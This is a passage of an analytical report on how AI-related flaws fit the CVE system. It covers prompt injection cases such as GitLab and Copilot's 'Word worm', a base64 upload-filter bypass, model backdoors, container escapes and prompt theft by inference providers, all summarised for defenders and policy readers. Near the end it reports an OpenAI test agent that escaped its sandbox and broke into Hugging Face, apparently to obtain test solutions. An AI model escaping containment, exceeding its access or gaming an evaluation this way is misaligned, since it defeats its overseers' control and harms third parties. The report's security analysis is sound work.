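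For coding assistants, the outcome depends on whether the user must approve a change. OX found that web content could also lead Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI to change their MCP configuration, but these products ask for the user's approval. Windsurf did not, and it was the only one in this group to receive a CVE ID. OX objects that users may approve a change without understanding it. That is plausible, but outsiders can still hold a supplier responsible if its approval step doesn't work as promised. Cursor, for example, once let an attacker alter a server's configuration after the user had approved it, without asking again. That flaw, CVE-2025-54136, was in Cursor, regardless of whether MCP's design is sound.

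The test also can't show whether MCP's makers should change the SDKs. A design that can be used securely may still lead many developers into the same error, as OX's reports suggest this one does. Safer interfaces or clearer warnings upstream could prevent many of those errors, even if every existing ID is assigned correctly.

So far the protocol's makers have not adopted OX's proposal. The next version of the specification came out on 28 July 2026, and the announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026) describes stricter authorisation checks and simpler connections to remote servers but lists no limit on the commands that STDIO can start. By then the decision was no longer Anthropic's alone, because in 2025 it began donating the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. A later change remains possible, since the project's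 security group refers questions about isolating STDIO processes to the working group on transports, according to Model Context Protocol.

### Insecure defaults and the Ray dispute

Rule 4.1.3, on insecure default settings, doesn't fit the SDK well, though critics of MCP might turn to it instead. STDIO has no default command, and in the LangChain adapter code that Cantina reproduces, the program stops with an error if the developer hasn't supplied one. OX also objects to a missing check rather than to a setting.

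The rule fits some downstream products better. MCPJam inspector, a tool for developing MCP servers, accepted connections from other machines by default, although its developers meant it for local use. An attacker could install a server on it with a single web request, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-23744*. The flaw received its own CVE ID, and version 1.4.3 fixed it.

Under the CVE Program's rule 4.1.3, CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should treat a default as a vulnerability if it enables direct exploitation or causes surprising, poorly documented behaviour. They may decide otherwise if the default is consistently well documented and widely known. A default can meet both descriptions, in which case the CNA has to use its judgement.

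Both apply to Ray, an open-source program, developed mainly by Anyscale, that spreads computing work such as model training across many machines. Its job interface is meant to accept and run code, but it did not check who sent it. Researchers reported this in 2023, and it was recorded as CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale disputed the record because its documentation told users to run Ray only inside a strictly controlled network. In its view, anyone who left the interface open to the internet had made a deployment mistake.

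In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray clusters since September 2023, stealing credentials and using the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo also warned that some security scanners ignored the flaw because its record was marked as disputed. Anyscale was right that Ray could be run securely, but a warning in the documentation only helps operators who read it and configure their networks correctly, and many evidently hadn't.

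Applying rule 4.2.14 strictly would have made the problem harder to see. If the flaw lay in each exposed deployment, most would have received no ID, because rule 4.2.10 excludes private products. Ray's disputed record was therefore more useful than no record, even for someone who agreed with Anyscale about the cause. In late 2025, Ray's developers added an access token in version 2.52 as a second way to protect the interface, but operators had to turn it on themselves.

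### A broken promise in PyTorch

Loading a model file in PyTorch raised a similar question about documentation until its developers offered a safe mode. PyTorch traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding them, and these instructions can call functions, so a malicious file can run code on the computer that loads it. The documentation for both Python and PyTorch warns people to load only files they trust. If an application ignored this warning and loaded strangers' files in the ordinary way, the flaw was in the application.

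PyTorch's developers then added a setting called weights_only. It restricts loading to model weights and a short list of other permitted types, to stop files from calling arbitrary functions. The documentation presented this as the safer choice for files that might be hostile. But a researcher found that a crafted file could run code even with weights_only turned on. Version 2.6.0 fixed this flaw, CVE-2025-32434, which affects versions up to 2.5.1.

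In both cases, opening a model file runs the attacker's code. The second flaw nevertheless belongs to PyTorch, because the application's developer had followed the documentation and used the recommended protection. By adding a safe mode, PyTorch's developers took on responsibility for a danger they had previously left to their users. Anyscale, by contrast, had not promised an access check on Ray's job interface, and MCP's makers had not promised to inspect commands.

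Version 2.6 also made weights_only the default. Before that, the shortest way to load a file was unsafe, and a developer who had missed the warning could reasonably blame PyTorch's design. Now the protection is on unless a developer turns it off. Under Rule 4.1.3.5, CNAs should not treat such a well-documented change by an authorised user as a vulnerability, so PyTorch should not be blamed for it. If an application ships with the protection off and loads files from strangers, the vulnerability is in the application.

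## When a model's behaviour counts as a vulnerability

PyTorch's developers could fix CVE-2025-32434 by correcting the code that loads files. A model that reveals its training data, or follows instructions in a stranger's email, has no faulty line of code to correct, and people disagree over whether it has a vulnerability. CNAs can't reject a report merely because it concerns AI, so the disagreement is over whether a model's bad behaviour breaks a security policy and whether a CVE ID would help anyone.

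### NVIDIA's case against CVE IDs for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that the IDs should nearly always go to the software around a model. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also publishes AI software and models, sorts the CVE IDs that people propose for models into three categories:

- Application or framework vulnerabilities are flaws in the code that wraps or serves the model, such as careless handling of users' sessions. The ID belongs to that code.
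- Supply chain issues include tampered weights and poisoned datasets. NVIDIA would mostly leave these to checks on where files came from.
- Statistical behaviours include memorising data, bias and susceptibility to misleading inputs. NVIDIA does not regard these as vulnerabilities and expects application developers to design around them.

NVIDIA then asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is unique to this model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA expects both answers to be no in almost all cases, because any model that people can query without restriction is open to the same families of attack.

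NVIDIA compares these attacks to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker works out secret data one bit at a time from the application's responses. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the application, which let the attacker's text into the query. NVIDIA argues that a model under attack is likewise only "performing inference as designed", and that the application should have controlled who could query the model and how.

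Whether a model's behaviour counts as a vulnerability depends largely on the model's "intended function". Suppliers train models to refuse certain requests and to prioritise the system prompt over text found in a document, so the intended function includes more than turning inputs into outputs according to the weights. If it were only that, a model could hardly ever fail. In the PyTorch case, the developers were responsible for a protection's failures because they had offered it. A supplier that advertises a model's resistance to prompt injection might also take on some responsibility, though much less if it discloses in the model card that the training sometimes fails.

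The second question is not part of the CVE rules, which allow an ID even if it doesn't help users fix anything. Microsoft and Google already publish "no action" CVE IDs for flaws in their cloud services that customers don't have to do anything about, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2024). A company that calls a hosted model would be in much the same position as those customers once the supplier replaced a faulty version.

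### Five kinds of attack

NVIDIA's argument works well for model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. NVIDIA blames unlimited queries and overly detailed outputs, such as raw scores for each possible answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) cites an early CVE record that fits this explanation, CVE-2019-20634, about an email filter from the security company Proofpoint that put its scores in message headers. An attacker could collect the scores, build a copy of the filter's model and learn how to write emails that would get through. Removing the scores would block this route without retraining. Under rule 4.1.6, evading an imperfect filter would not normally count as a vulnerability today, but leaking the scores that make evasion easy is a more specific mistake.

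The argument is weaker for training data. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training set. In data reconstruction, the attacker gets the model to reproduce the record. NVIDIA regards both as normal behaviour and recommends differential privacy or query monitoring "at the system level". But differential privacy usually changes the model itself, by adding noise during training to limit the influence of any single record. Query monitoring can't protect open weights that an attacker runs on their own machine. If one version of a model can reproduce a patient's medical file and the retrained version can't, the leak violates confidentiality and is specific to one version, so there is a good case for answering yes to both of NVIDIA's questions.

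A general susceptibility to such attacks is different. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes separate "AI-CVE" IDs. In its worked example, an attacker trains "shadow models" on data similar to the target's to mimic the target's behaviour. The entry lists Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services as the affected products but doesn't identify which model to replace, so it is a good example of the kind of record NVIDIA objects to.

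Adversarial inputs are inputs that an attacker has altered to mislead a model. For example, changes too small for a person to see can make an image classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. NVIDIA rightly argues that this weakness is so widespread among classifiers that giving each one a vulnerability ID would tell users little. It also says the application should detect or limit such inputs, but that is hard for developers when the altered image looks normal. More robust training may help more, and only the model's supplier can provide it.

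NVIDIA treats jailbreaks as another kind of adversarial input. Most would not qualify for a CVE ID even if they worked on only one model. The user obtains text that the supplier wanted to withhold, but nobody's data leaks or changes and the service keeps running. The output may still be dangerous, as with instructions for making a weapon, but the CVE definition doesn't cover that kind of harm.

NVIDIA makes its one exception for deliberately backdoored weights. An attacker who can add training examples can teach a model to misbehave whenever a hidden trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears. NVIDIA accepts that such a model "may warrant CVE-level tracking", because the weights are a distinct file and the flaw is reproducible. (A pickle file that runs code while loading is a separate problem, which NVIDIA assigns to the file format or the loading software.) Even for backdoors, NVIDIA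 often prefers checks on the origin and authenticity of files. These checks would catch a swapped file, but not one from a supplier that had unknowingly trained on poisoned data, because that file is authentic.

The CVE rules cover only some of these cases. If an attacker tampers with a legitimate model, a CNA may treat it as vulnerable under rule 4.1.8. If the attacker instead builds a malicious model and uploads it under a plausible name, rule 4.1.7 on malware probably prohibits assigning a CVE ID, even though both models could contain the same backdoor. A model that its own supplier poisoned by accident doesn't clearly fit either rule.

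### What users lose without an ID

*Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that this leaves security teams with blind spots. The CVE Program covers vulnerabilities rather than malicious components, so it excludes backdoored models and poisoned datasets. Palo Alto Networks wants to catalogue such risks and give them identifiers within existing systems like the CVE Program, because organisations already use them. It agrees with NVIDIA that backdoored weights sometimes need tracking, but it would also cover attacks that extract training data, which NVIDIA leaves to application developers.

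An invented case shows why users might want an ID for a model. A laboratory discovers that version 3 of its open-weight model approves any invoice containing a certain phrase, and retrains it as version 3.1. Thousands of companies still have copies of version 3. Their own code has no bug and their libraries are up to date, so a scanner that looks for CVE IDs finds nothing. A company would learn of the problem only if someone there read the laboratory's announcement. Zafran, a security company, adds that detections are harder to write and repair deadlines are harder to agree on when researchers describe the same data-poisoning method differently.

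Retraining also makes such records harder to write than records for code. A patch usually removes a bug, but version 3.1 might still approve one such invoice in a thousand, and the laboratory would have to decide whether to list that version as fixed. Counting vulnerabilities is also difficult, because if one round of training reduces two kinds of bad behaviour, it may be impossible to say whether either is independently fixable. Under the rules, a CNA that can't tell should assign one ID, and a record doesn't need a complete fix. The record would still have to state what the supplier measured and how often the bad behaviour remained.

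Researchers disagree about how far existing disclosure processes can be adapted to AI. *Position* (2024) argues that adapting them to AI security is "doomed to fail", partly because nobody has settled who owns a vulnerability in an AI system. Kian and Ferguson (2025) took up the same question for RAND at VulnCon 2025, a vulnerability management conference. Their talk, *Identifying and Assigning AI Model Vulnerabilities*, compared AI flaws with the existing CVE, CWE and CVSS schemes and presented two newer frameworks for disclosing flaws. A review published with the talk's summary calls it a literature survey without new data, so it is better evidence that the question is open than that the CVE system has failed. *FLARE-AI* (2026) is more moderate. It acknowledges that MITRE recognises some machine-learning CVEs but finds no precedent for many other cases, and notes that coordination is especially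 hard when one flaw affects several AI systems.

A separate catalogue, the AI Vulnerability Database, already exists, but it is small. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 public entries in it, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. The database relies on contributors and does not cover problems that arise in deployment. These limits support Palo Alto Networks' preference for extending a system that people already check.

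### Does the SQL comparison hold?

SQL injection has a reliable remedy. The developer writes the command in advance and passes the user's text separately, and the database never treats that text as a command. Because this secure method is available, it is fair to blame an application that doesn't use it.

Language models have no enforced boundary between instructions and data, as David C of the National Cyber Security Centre pointed out. A developer can mark outside text as untrusted and tell the model to ignore instructions in it, but the model may follow them anyway. In August 2026, the United Nations University described the problem as still unsolved across the industry.

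This difference matters under rule 4.2.14, which calls for one shared ID when there is no secure way to use a function. The rule arguably supports a single ID for prompt injection, covering every application that feeds outside text to a model, but that ID would be useless in practice because it would apply to nearly every AI assistant and no update would ever clear it.

A better answer is to secure the application by limiting the model's permissions. The developer of the office assistant can't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in a stranger's email, but can prevent it from searching confidential documents while it handles that email, or require an employee to approve each outgoing message. NVIDIA's conclusion still holds in such cases, but for a different reason than in the SQL comparison. The application is at fault because it gives too much authority to a component that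 anyone can mislead.

Some tasks need most of the permissions the model has been given. *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attack in which hidden instructions in a Word document make Microsoft 365 Copilot alter figures in a report. Copilot also copies the instructions into the finished file, which can then infect the next document. Neither of Microsoft's two fixes closed the underlying flaw. An assistant that writes reports must read source documents and write figures, so removing those permissions would remove the feature. Microsoft could show users where each number came from or strip hidden text before the model reads it, but an attacker might get around the stripping by using visible text. The model's weakness therefore accounts for more of the problem here than it does when permissions can be removed, and the application's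 developer has fewer good fixes.

### How prompt injection becomes an application's vulnerability

The CWE catalogue lists this type of mistake as CWE-1427. According to CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a product has this weakness if it builds prompts from outside data in a way that causes the model to confuse users' input with the developer's directives. By this definition, the mistake is in how the product builds its prompts rather than in the model. No known way of building prompts reliably prevents this confusion, so almost any product that puts outside text in a prompt has the weakness to some degree. It becomes a vulnerability when an attacker can use it to cause harm.

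CVE-2024-3303 is a clear example, affecting the Enterprise Edition of GitLab, a platform where teams store code and discuss problems in entries called issues. The CVE Program's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025) states that an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, which only certain people can see. According to the components of its severity score, the attacker needed an account with few privileges, and another person had to take some action.

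This case passes the tests without anyone having to decide whether the model was defective. GitLab promises to keep private issues private, and the attack broke that promise. The flaw affects versions from 16.0 up to the fixed releases 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2, so a customer can check a version number and upgrade. The record doesn't name a model. GitLab, acting as the CNA for its own product, reserved the ID in April 2024 and published the record in February 2025.

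Other suppliers can also use the record to rule themselves out. Debian's *CVE-2024-3303* marks the Linux distribution's GitLab package as unaffected because the flaw is specific to the Enterprise Edition. GitLab and NVD scored the flaw differently. GitLab gave it 6.4 out of 10, judging the attack difficult and the possible harm to integrity high. NVD gave it 5.7, as cve.yack.one's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025) shows. NVD judged the attack easier but found no harm to integrity, which seems closer to the record, since it describes only the theft of text.

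A flaw in Windsurf, the code editor from the MCP dispute, is harder to classify. The security company Tenable assigned it the ID CVE-2025-36730. An attacker puts instructions in a file's name, Windsurf adds the name to the user's prompt, and the model follows the instructions. The CVE description specifies version 1.10.7 of the editor "using SWE-1 model", but the field for affected products lists only Windsurf. The record doesn't establish whether the attack works with other models. If it fails with them, a user could avoid the flaw by switching models, but a scanner that reads only the product field wouldn't take the model into account.

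CIRCL also lists three records for Salesforce's coding tools under CWE-1427, each of which gives a fixed version. The main field of one, CVE-2025-64318, lists versions before 1.12.1 as affected, but a second field meant for automatic matching stops at 1.11.6. A scanner that relied on the second field would miss the affected versions in between. Users depend on accurate records even when everyone agrees that a flaw belongs to an application.

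### Microsoft's severity classification

Microsoft publishes the criteria, often called a bug bar, that it uses to decide which reports about its own AI systems deserve a security update. It rates prompt injections by what the attacker achieves. An injection is rated critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click something, the rating drops one level to important. The same levels apply to adversarial inputs.

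For attacks that use a model's answers to infer hidden information, severity depends on how sensitive the information is:

| What the attacker infers or extracts | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
| Records from the training data | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A sensitive attribute of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
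| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Another user's input to the model | Important | Low | Low |

These attacks count only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident in the result. Microsoft does not treat system prompt extraction as a vulnerability. It handles reports of harmful content separately, classifying each as in or out of scope without a severity rating. A jailbreak that only produces offensive text would fall into this category.

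Microsoft treats model theft and training-data leaks as vulnerabilities, whereas NVIDIA calls them normal inference. These positions are closer in practice than they appear, because they serve different purposes. Microsoft is grading systems in which it often controls both the model and the application, so it can accept a report and issue a fix without first deciding which was at fault. NVIDIA is concerned with what to write in a public record, which has to name a product.

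### The dispute over Copilot

In early 2026 the security engineer John Russell published four findings about Microsoft's Copilot that Microsoft had declined to treat as vulnerabilities. The IT company TecnetOne describes them in a blog post. Russell used direct and indirect prompt injection to reveal the system prompt. He got around file-type restrictions by encoding a forbidden file as plain text, using base64, and reconstructing it inside the session. He also ran commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment. Microsoft replied that none of this crossed a security boundary, because the effects stayed within the user's own session and gave no access to unauthorised data or extra privileges.

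Under Microsoft's published criteria, revealing a system prompt is not a vulnerability in itself. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, largely agrees, but makes exceptions if the prompt contains sensitive data or the product relies on it to enforce security. Running commands in an isolated environment is also harmless to others as long as the isolation holds.

Russell's strongest finding is the upload bypass, because Microsoft had deliberately blocked those files and the block didn't work. A check that someone can bypass just by encoding a file looks more like an implementation mistake than an inherent limit of AI. To meet the CVE definition, the bypass would still need a security consequence, such as a file that harmed the service or reached another user.

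Russell also argued that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs, so the problem couldn't be inherent in language models. HackingPassion, a personal blog, reports the same comparison. The comparison is good evidence that a supplier can block those particular inputs, but it doesn't establish that Claude would refuse a reworded version. It also doesn't show that either product exposed anything its supplier had promised to protect.

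Microsoft does assign CVE IDs when Copilot exposes a victim's data. The security company Varonis found a way to steal data from Copilot using malicious links and false entries in its stored memory. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, Microsoft gave the attack the ID CVE-2026-24301 and a severity score of 8.8, and fixed it on its own servers. Both this attack and Russell's depend on the model following instructions it should have ignored, but according to Microsoft, they differ because Russell affected only his own session.

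This test is clear, but it measures only present harm. If a later version of Copilot stored secrets in its system prompt or shared the Linux environment between users, the behaviour Russell reported could become a vulnerability even if the model stayed the same.

### How many CVE records concern AI

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, AISec workshop, 2025) measured how often such problems reach the CVE list, using about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. Maugeri built a system of several AI agents. One agent classified each record as Non-AI, AI Supply Chain (traditional vulnerabilities in the software that AI depends on) or Adversarial AI (attacks on the AI itself), and another criticised the result. The system then matched the adversarial records to NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning.

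| Category | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI Supply Chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-related | 1.57% | 2,010 |

The numbers in the last column are calculated from the rounded percentages. They are sensitive to classification errors because AI-related records are so rare. If the system wrongly labelled 0.5% of the non-AI records as adversarial, it would produce about 630 false entries, nearly as many as the whole category contains.

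Counts depend even more on how "AI-related" is defined. Black Kite's *The AI Factor* cites a count by the security company Trend Micro of over 2,100 AI-related CVE records in 2025, or 4.42% of that year's total. That one-year count exceeds Maugeri's total for the whole period. Trend Micro probably used a much broader definition, so comparing the two figures is not a reliable way to measure growth.

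The CVE list isn't a fair test of NVIDIA's view that most flaws are in the surrounding software, although Maugeri's split of roughly two to one appears to support it. If CNAs rarely assign IDs for model behaviour, few such problems will appear in the list, however common they are. Maugeri found that some of NIST's attack categories had little coverage and called for more detailed records.

### The CVE Program's draft playbook

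The CVE Program has been working on its own answer since August 2024, when, according to Zafran, it formed an AI Working Group. That December the group prepared a survey on what is "CVE-able" in AI. A member of the CVE Board warned that outside organisations might define the scope if the program didn't. By May 2025, according to the CVE Board, the group was also planning tags for AI-related records.

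In October 2025 the group presented a draft playbook for organisations that release AI-enabled products. According to CVE Board minutes, the playbook mainly covers prompt injection and bugs in loading model files. The group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's position. The Board had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and it went on to discuss the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

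Progress since then is hard to see. In July 2026 the CVE Program (2026) held a public forum on AI for which more than 700 people registered, but it dealt with the large number of vulnerabilities that AI tools are finding in other software, and its notes do not mention the playbook. The draft's two main subjects are the easier ones, since both can usually be traced to an application or a library with a version number. The October minutes do not mention memorised training data or backdoored weights, the cases where a CNA would most need guidance.

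## Flaws in hosting platforms and what they expose

A product can leak data even if its model works as intended, because the computer running the model normally has to hold prompts and answers in readable form. Anyone who controls that computer can copy this data without prompting the model. How far the damage spreads depends on the kind of hosting.

### Three kinds of hosting

Customers who rent computing run their own software on a provider's machines. The provider promises that one customer's programs can't reach another's. If this isolation fails, an attacker can reach other customers on the same machine or cluster, whichever models those customers use.

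A managed service, or inference provider, runs the model and answers prompts sent over the internet. Its customers share both its software and its machines. It promises to keep prompts confidential and sometimes offers Zero Data Retention, which means it doesn't routinely store prompts or answers after processing them. A failure in the service can affect every product that sends it prompts.

A public repository, such as Hugging Face, stores model files and datasets for others to download. Users expect that only the owner can change a file and that private files stay private. If an attacker replaces a popular model file, the damage can reach products running on other machines. Copies downloaded before the replacement are unaffected.

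### How an attacker escapes from a container

Many GPU services run each customer's software in a container, which packages a program with its files and limits the program's access to the rest of the machine. Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system. An escape occurs when a program gains access to the machine outside its container, called the host.

A container that needs a GPU also needs the host's NVIDIA drivers, and the NVIDIA Container Toolkit makes that connection. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes how a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, exposed other customers:

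1. A malicious customer uploads a container image, the file from which the service starts a container.
2. As the container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with administrator rights.
3. The helper inherits settings from the image, and one of them can make it load a library that the attacker has put there.
4. The library runs with the helper's rights, so the attacker controls the host and can read or alter every other customer's data and models on it.

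The other customers are not at fault and can't fix the problem by updating their own containers. Whoever runs the host has to update the toolkit. The CVE ID belongs to NVIDIA's toolkit because it contains the faulty helper, although the cloud provider broke its promise to keep customers apart.

Wiz, a cloud security company, argues that containers are not a strong barrier and that providers should add a stronger one, such as virtualisation. Microsoft takes a similar view of its Windows Server Containers. If each customer's containers ran in a separate virtual machine, this escape would give attackers control only of a virtual machine they were already renting.

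The Hacker News (2025) reported Wiz's estimate that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. That is probably the share that contained a vulnerable toolkit, and many of those would run only their owner's images, with no other customers involved. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* includes a July 2025 CISA assessment that lists no known exploitation but a "total" technical impact. Wiz also warns that whether a host is reachable from the internet is irrelevant, because the attack arrives inside an image. A security team that patches internet-facing machines first could therefore leave the most exposed GPU hosts until last.

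The toolkit had a similar flaw before this one and another serious one after it:

| CVE ID | Affected toolkit versions | Mistake | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Up to 1.16.1, in the default configuration | The toolkit checks something that an attacker can change before the toolkit uses it | Access to the host's files |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Up to 1.17.7 | A privileged helper inherits settings from the image | Control of the host |
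| CVE-2026-24260 | Up to 1.19.0 | Another gap between a check and its use | Running code, gaining privileges and altering data |

AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, lists NVIDIA as both developer and deployer in its entry for the 2024 toolkit flaw. Listing NVIDIA as the deployer is misleading because cloud providers and their customers also deploy the toolkit and have to update it.

NVIDIA published the 2026 record on 1 July with a score of 8.5, according to Lutra Security's copy, *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). The score's breakdown indicates that the damage can extend beyond the vulnerable component. This could mean a container escape, but the record doesn't describe one.

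Fixes for this flaw reached customers through different suppliers. Amazon Linux's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-297* (2026) announced a corrected package on 20 July, 19 days after the record appeared. *CVE-2026-24260* from Red Hat states that Red Hat's current systems ship version 1.19.1, which has the fix. As with PyTorch on a hosted model, customers who only upload containers have to ask the provider which version it runs.

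### Tests of isolation at AI services

Before it found the 2025 flaw, Wiz had already begun testing whether AI services keep their customers isolated from one another. Its early targets included Hugging Face and Replicate, both studied in 2024, and SAP's AI Core. By July 2025 it had reported that similar container escapes gave it access to sensitive customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean. These results don't establish that either service is vulnerable today, but they show that customers of several companies depended on the same weak kind of barrier.

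*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a 2026 test of whether managed services keep prompts confidential. The security company Dragos planted canary tokens in about two million prompts. A canary token is a secret that raises an alarm when someone uses it. The tokens in this test were unique web links and fake keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. Each token went to only one place, so any use of it meant that someone or something had read that prompt.

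Attackers had broken into three inference providers, none of which knew until researchers told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the largest breach, the thief obtained all of the couple of hundred keys that Dragos had sent to one provider, each in a single request, during short periods in late October. Some of those requests had been rejected by the provider before any model ran, so the attacker must have been copying traffic as it arrived, which no improvement to the model could have prevented.

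Some of the stolen requests were sent with the Zero Data Retention setting. Moore wrote that a privacy setting doesn't help when the attacker is already inside. This one controls what the provider stores, but the attacker was copying requests in transit.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Sellers on an AI marketplace offered models at the lowest prices and logged what customers sent, and one routing service quietly forwarded some of its traffic to that marketplace. Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, argues that the whole affair was "no security breach", only providers breaking their promises. That description fits the sellers but not the three providers that attackers had broken into.

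The test is strong evidence that these leaks happened, but services where nobody used the canary key may have leaked too, because a thief may copy a prompt and ignore the key in it. The test also shows which host failed, but not how the attacker got in.

### What the application can't protect, and what moving the model changes

Suppose the office assistant from earlier runs on a managed service. Its permission checks correctly prevent most staff from opening salary files. When an authorized manager asks a question about those files, the assistant sends the relevant passages to the model, and an attacker inside the host can copy them. The assistant's permission checks can't prevent this because the attacker never uses the assistant. The company can reduce the loss by sending fewer documents or removing names first, but it can't hide text that the model needs to read.

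A failing host can also damage a sound model. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, reports that University of Toronto researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in GPU memory. An identical copy of the weights on another machine would have worked normally.

For the same reason, a breach at one host is not evidence against the same model on other hosts. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to other companies' models, offers more than 600 models through over 80 providers. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that after the Dragos findings, OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew 125 endpoints from Zero Data Retention. An endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model, so OpenRouter could act against a provider without judging the models it ran. Rašić advises customers to specify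 which providers may receive their requests. If customers choose only a model, the gateway selects the provider.

However, a model bought from another company may still run on its developer's systems. Dragos found that a Chinese AI laboratory it did not name had fetched the links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models. Prompts sent to American companies that resold those models triggered the same scraper. A customer who wants to avoid a particular host therefore needs to know which companies process the prompts, including any behind the seller.

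### Flaws in a repository and malicious files stored there

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the test's solutions. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agent got in through the system that automatically processes uploaded datasets. A malicious dataset file made the system return its own local files, including secrets. A second flaw, in how the system filled in templates, let the agent run code. The intruder then took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

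The attack began with a malicious dataset, but the vulnerabilities were in Hugging Face's processing system, so deleting the dataset would have left the system open to another malicious dataset. Hugging Face closed both attack routes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

The agent might have been able to alter models that many products download, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models and verified that its published packages were clean. The agent accessed five customer datasets. The likely risk for most users was therefore to their accounts, and the company advised them to replace their access tokens. The agent entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, so it can't have altered any copy of a model that a company downloaded before then.

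A repository that is working correctly can also contain a malicious file. Some files run code when a program loads them, as the PyTorch case showed, but others are harmful without doing so. *Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the security company HiddenLayer changed one string in a model's configuration file. The change replaced legitimate commands with malicious ones and could make an AI agent send out credentials. The weights were untouched, and no existing scanner detected the change. A company that verifies only the weights would miss it, so it also needs to check the files that come with them.

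The remedy is to remove the file and warn everyone who downloaded it. If the uploader built it as malware, the CVE rules prohibit assigning it an ID, and the repository's software has no bug to record.

Sometimes an attack exploits a flaw in one product and delivers malware stored on another. Plushcap's *CVE-2026-39987 update* summarises research by the security company Sysdig on attackers who exploited marimo, a Python notebook program, and delivered malware through Hugging Face Spaces, which hosts small applications. Hugging Face can take down the malware, but marimo's users still have to update because the vulnerability is in marimo.

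### Platform flaws and customers' mistakes

The agent that attacked Hugging Face worked from a sandbox on Modal, a company that rents out computing power. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's report, which described an environment "hosted on a third-party provider's infrastructure". A reader could easily conclude from this wording that Modal had been breached.

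Modal replied that a customer had published an endpoint where anyone on the internet could run code without logging in. The agent's code stayed inside that customer's container, and no other customer was affected. Modal had an interest in this conclusion, but the summary of Hugging Face's timeline supports it. According to that summary, as quoted by Schneier on Security, the agent abused a code-testing tool "hosted by a user of a third-party infrastructure provider". Modal also says that it never exposes a sandbox without a login by default. If it did, it would have shared more of the blame.

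Surveys of exposed AI servers mostly find this sort of mistake, though how common it appears depends on what they count. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a September survey by Mysterium VPN researchers found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the internet. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which demands credentials before a server answers a web request. The other 98% were not necessarily open to attack, since some may have checked credentials in another way and others may have exposed nothing useful to an attacker.

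Other surveys measured something closer to unauthorised use. Two of them involve Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. Tailscale's *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025) describes a scan by Cisco's Talos team. Intruder, a security company, later sent the prompt "Hello" to servers that listed a model. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that Wiz tried an example administrator key on exposed copies of the model gateway LiteLLM.

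| Servers examined | Finding |
|---|---|
| 36,769 exposed AI endpoints | 2% had an HTTP authentication gate |
| About 1,100 exposed Ollama servers | About 20% hosted models open to unauthorised access |
| Over 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model | 31% answered without a login |
| 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways | 294, or 9.6%, accepted the example key |

The difference between Intruder's 31% and Cisco's 18% may come from the choice of servers rather than the worsening trend that Intruder sees. Intruder tested only servers that listed a model, while Cisco's scan included many that had none. The LiteLLM test is the most direct evidence of a serious mistake, because the key gives control of the gateway. But a scan can't establish whether a server holds valuable data or is a decoy that researchers set up.

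These percentages don't measure how common vulnerabilities are in hosting platforms. An operator who leaves a server open has usually misconfigured a working product. Ray's job interface was harder to classify because it had no access check to turn on when researchers first reported it.

### Why hosted flaws often have no CVE ID

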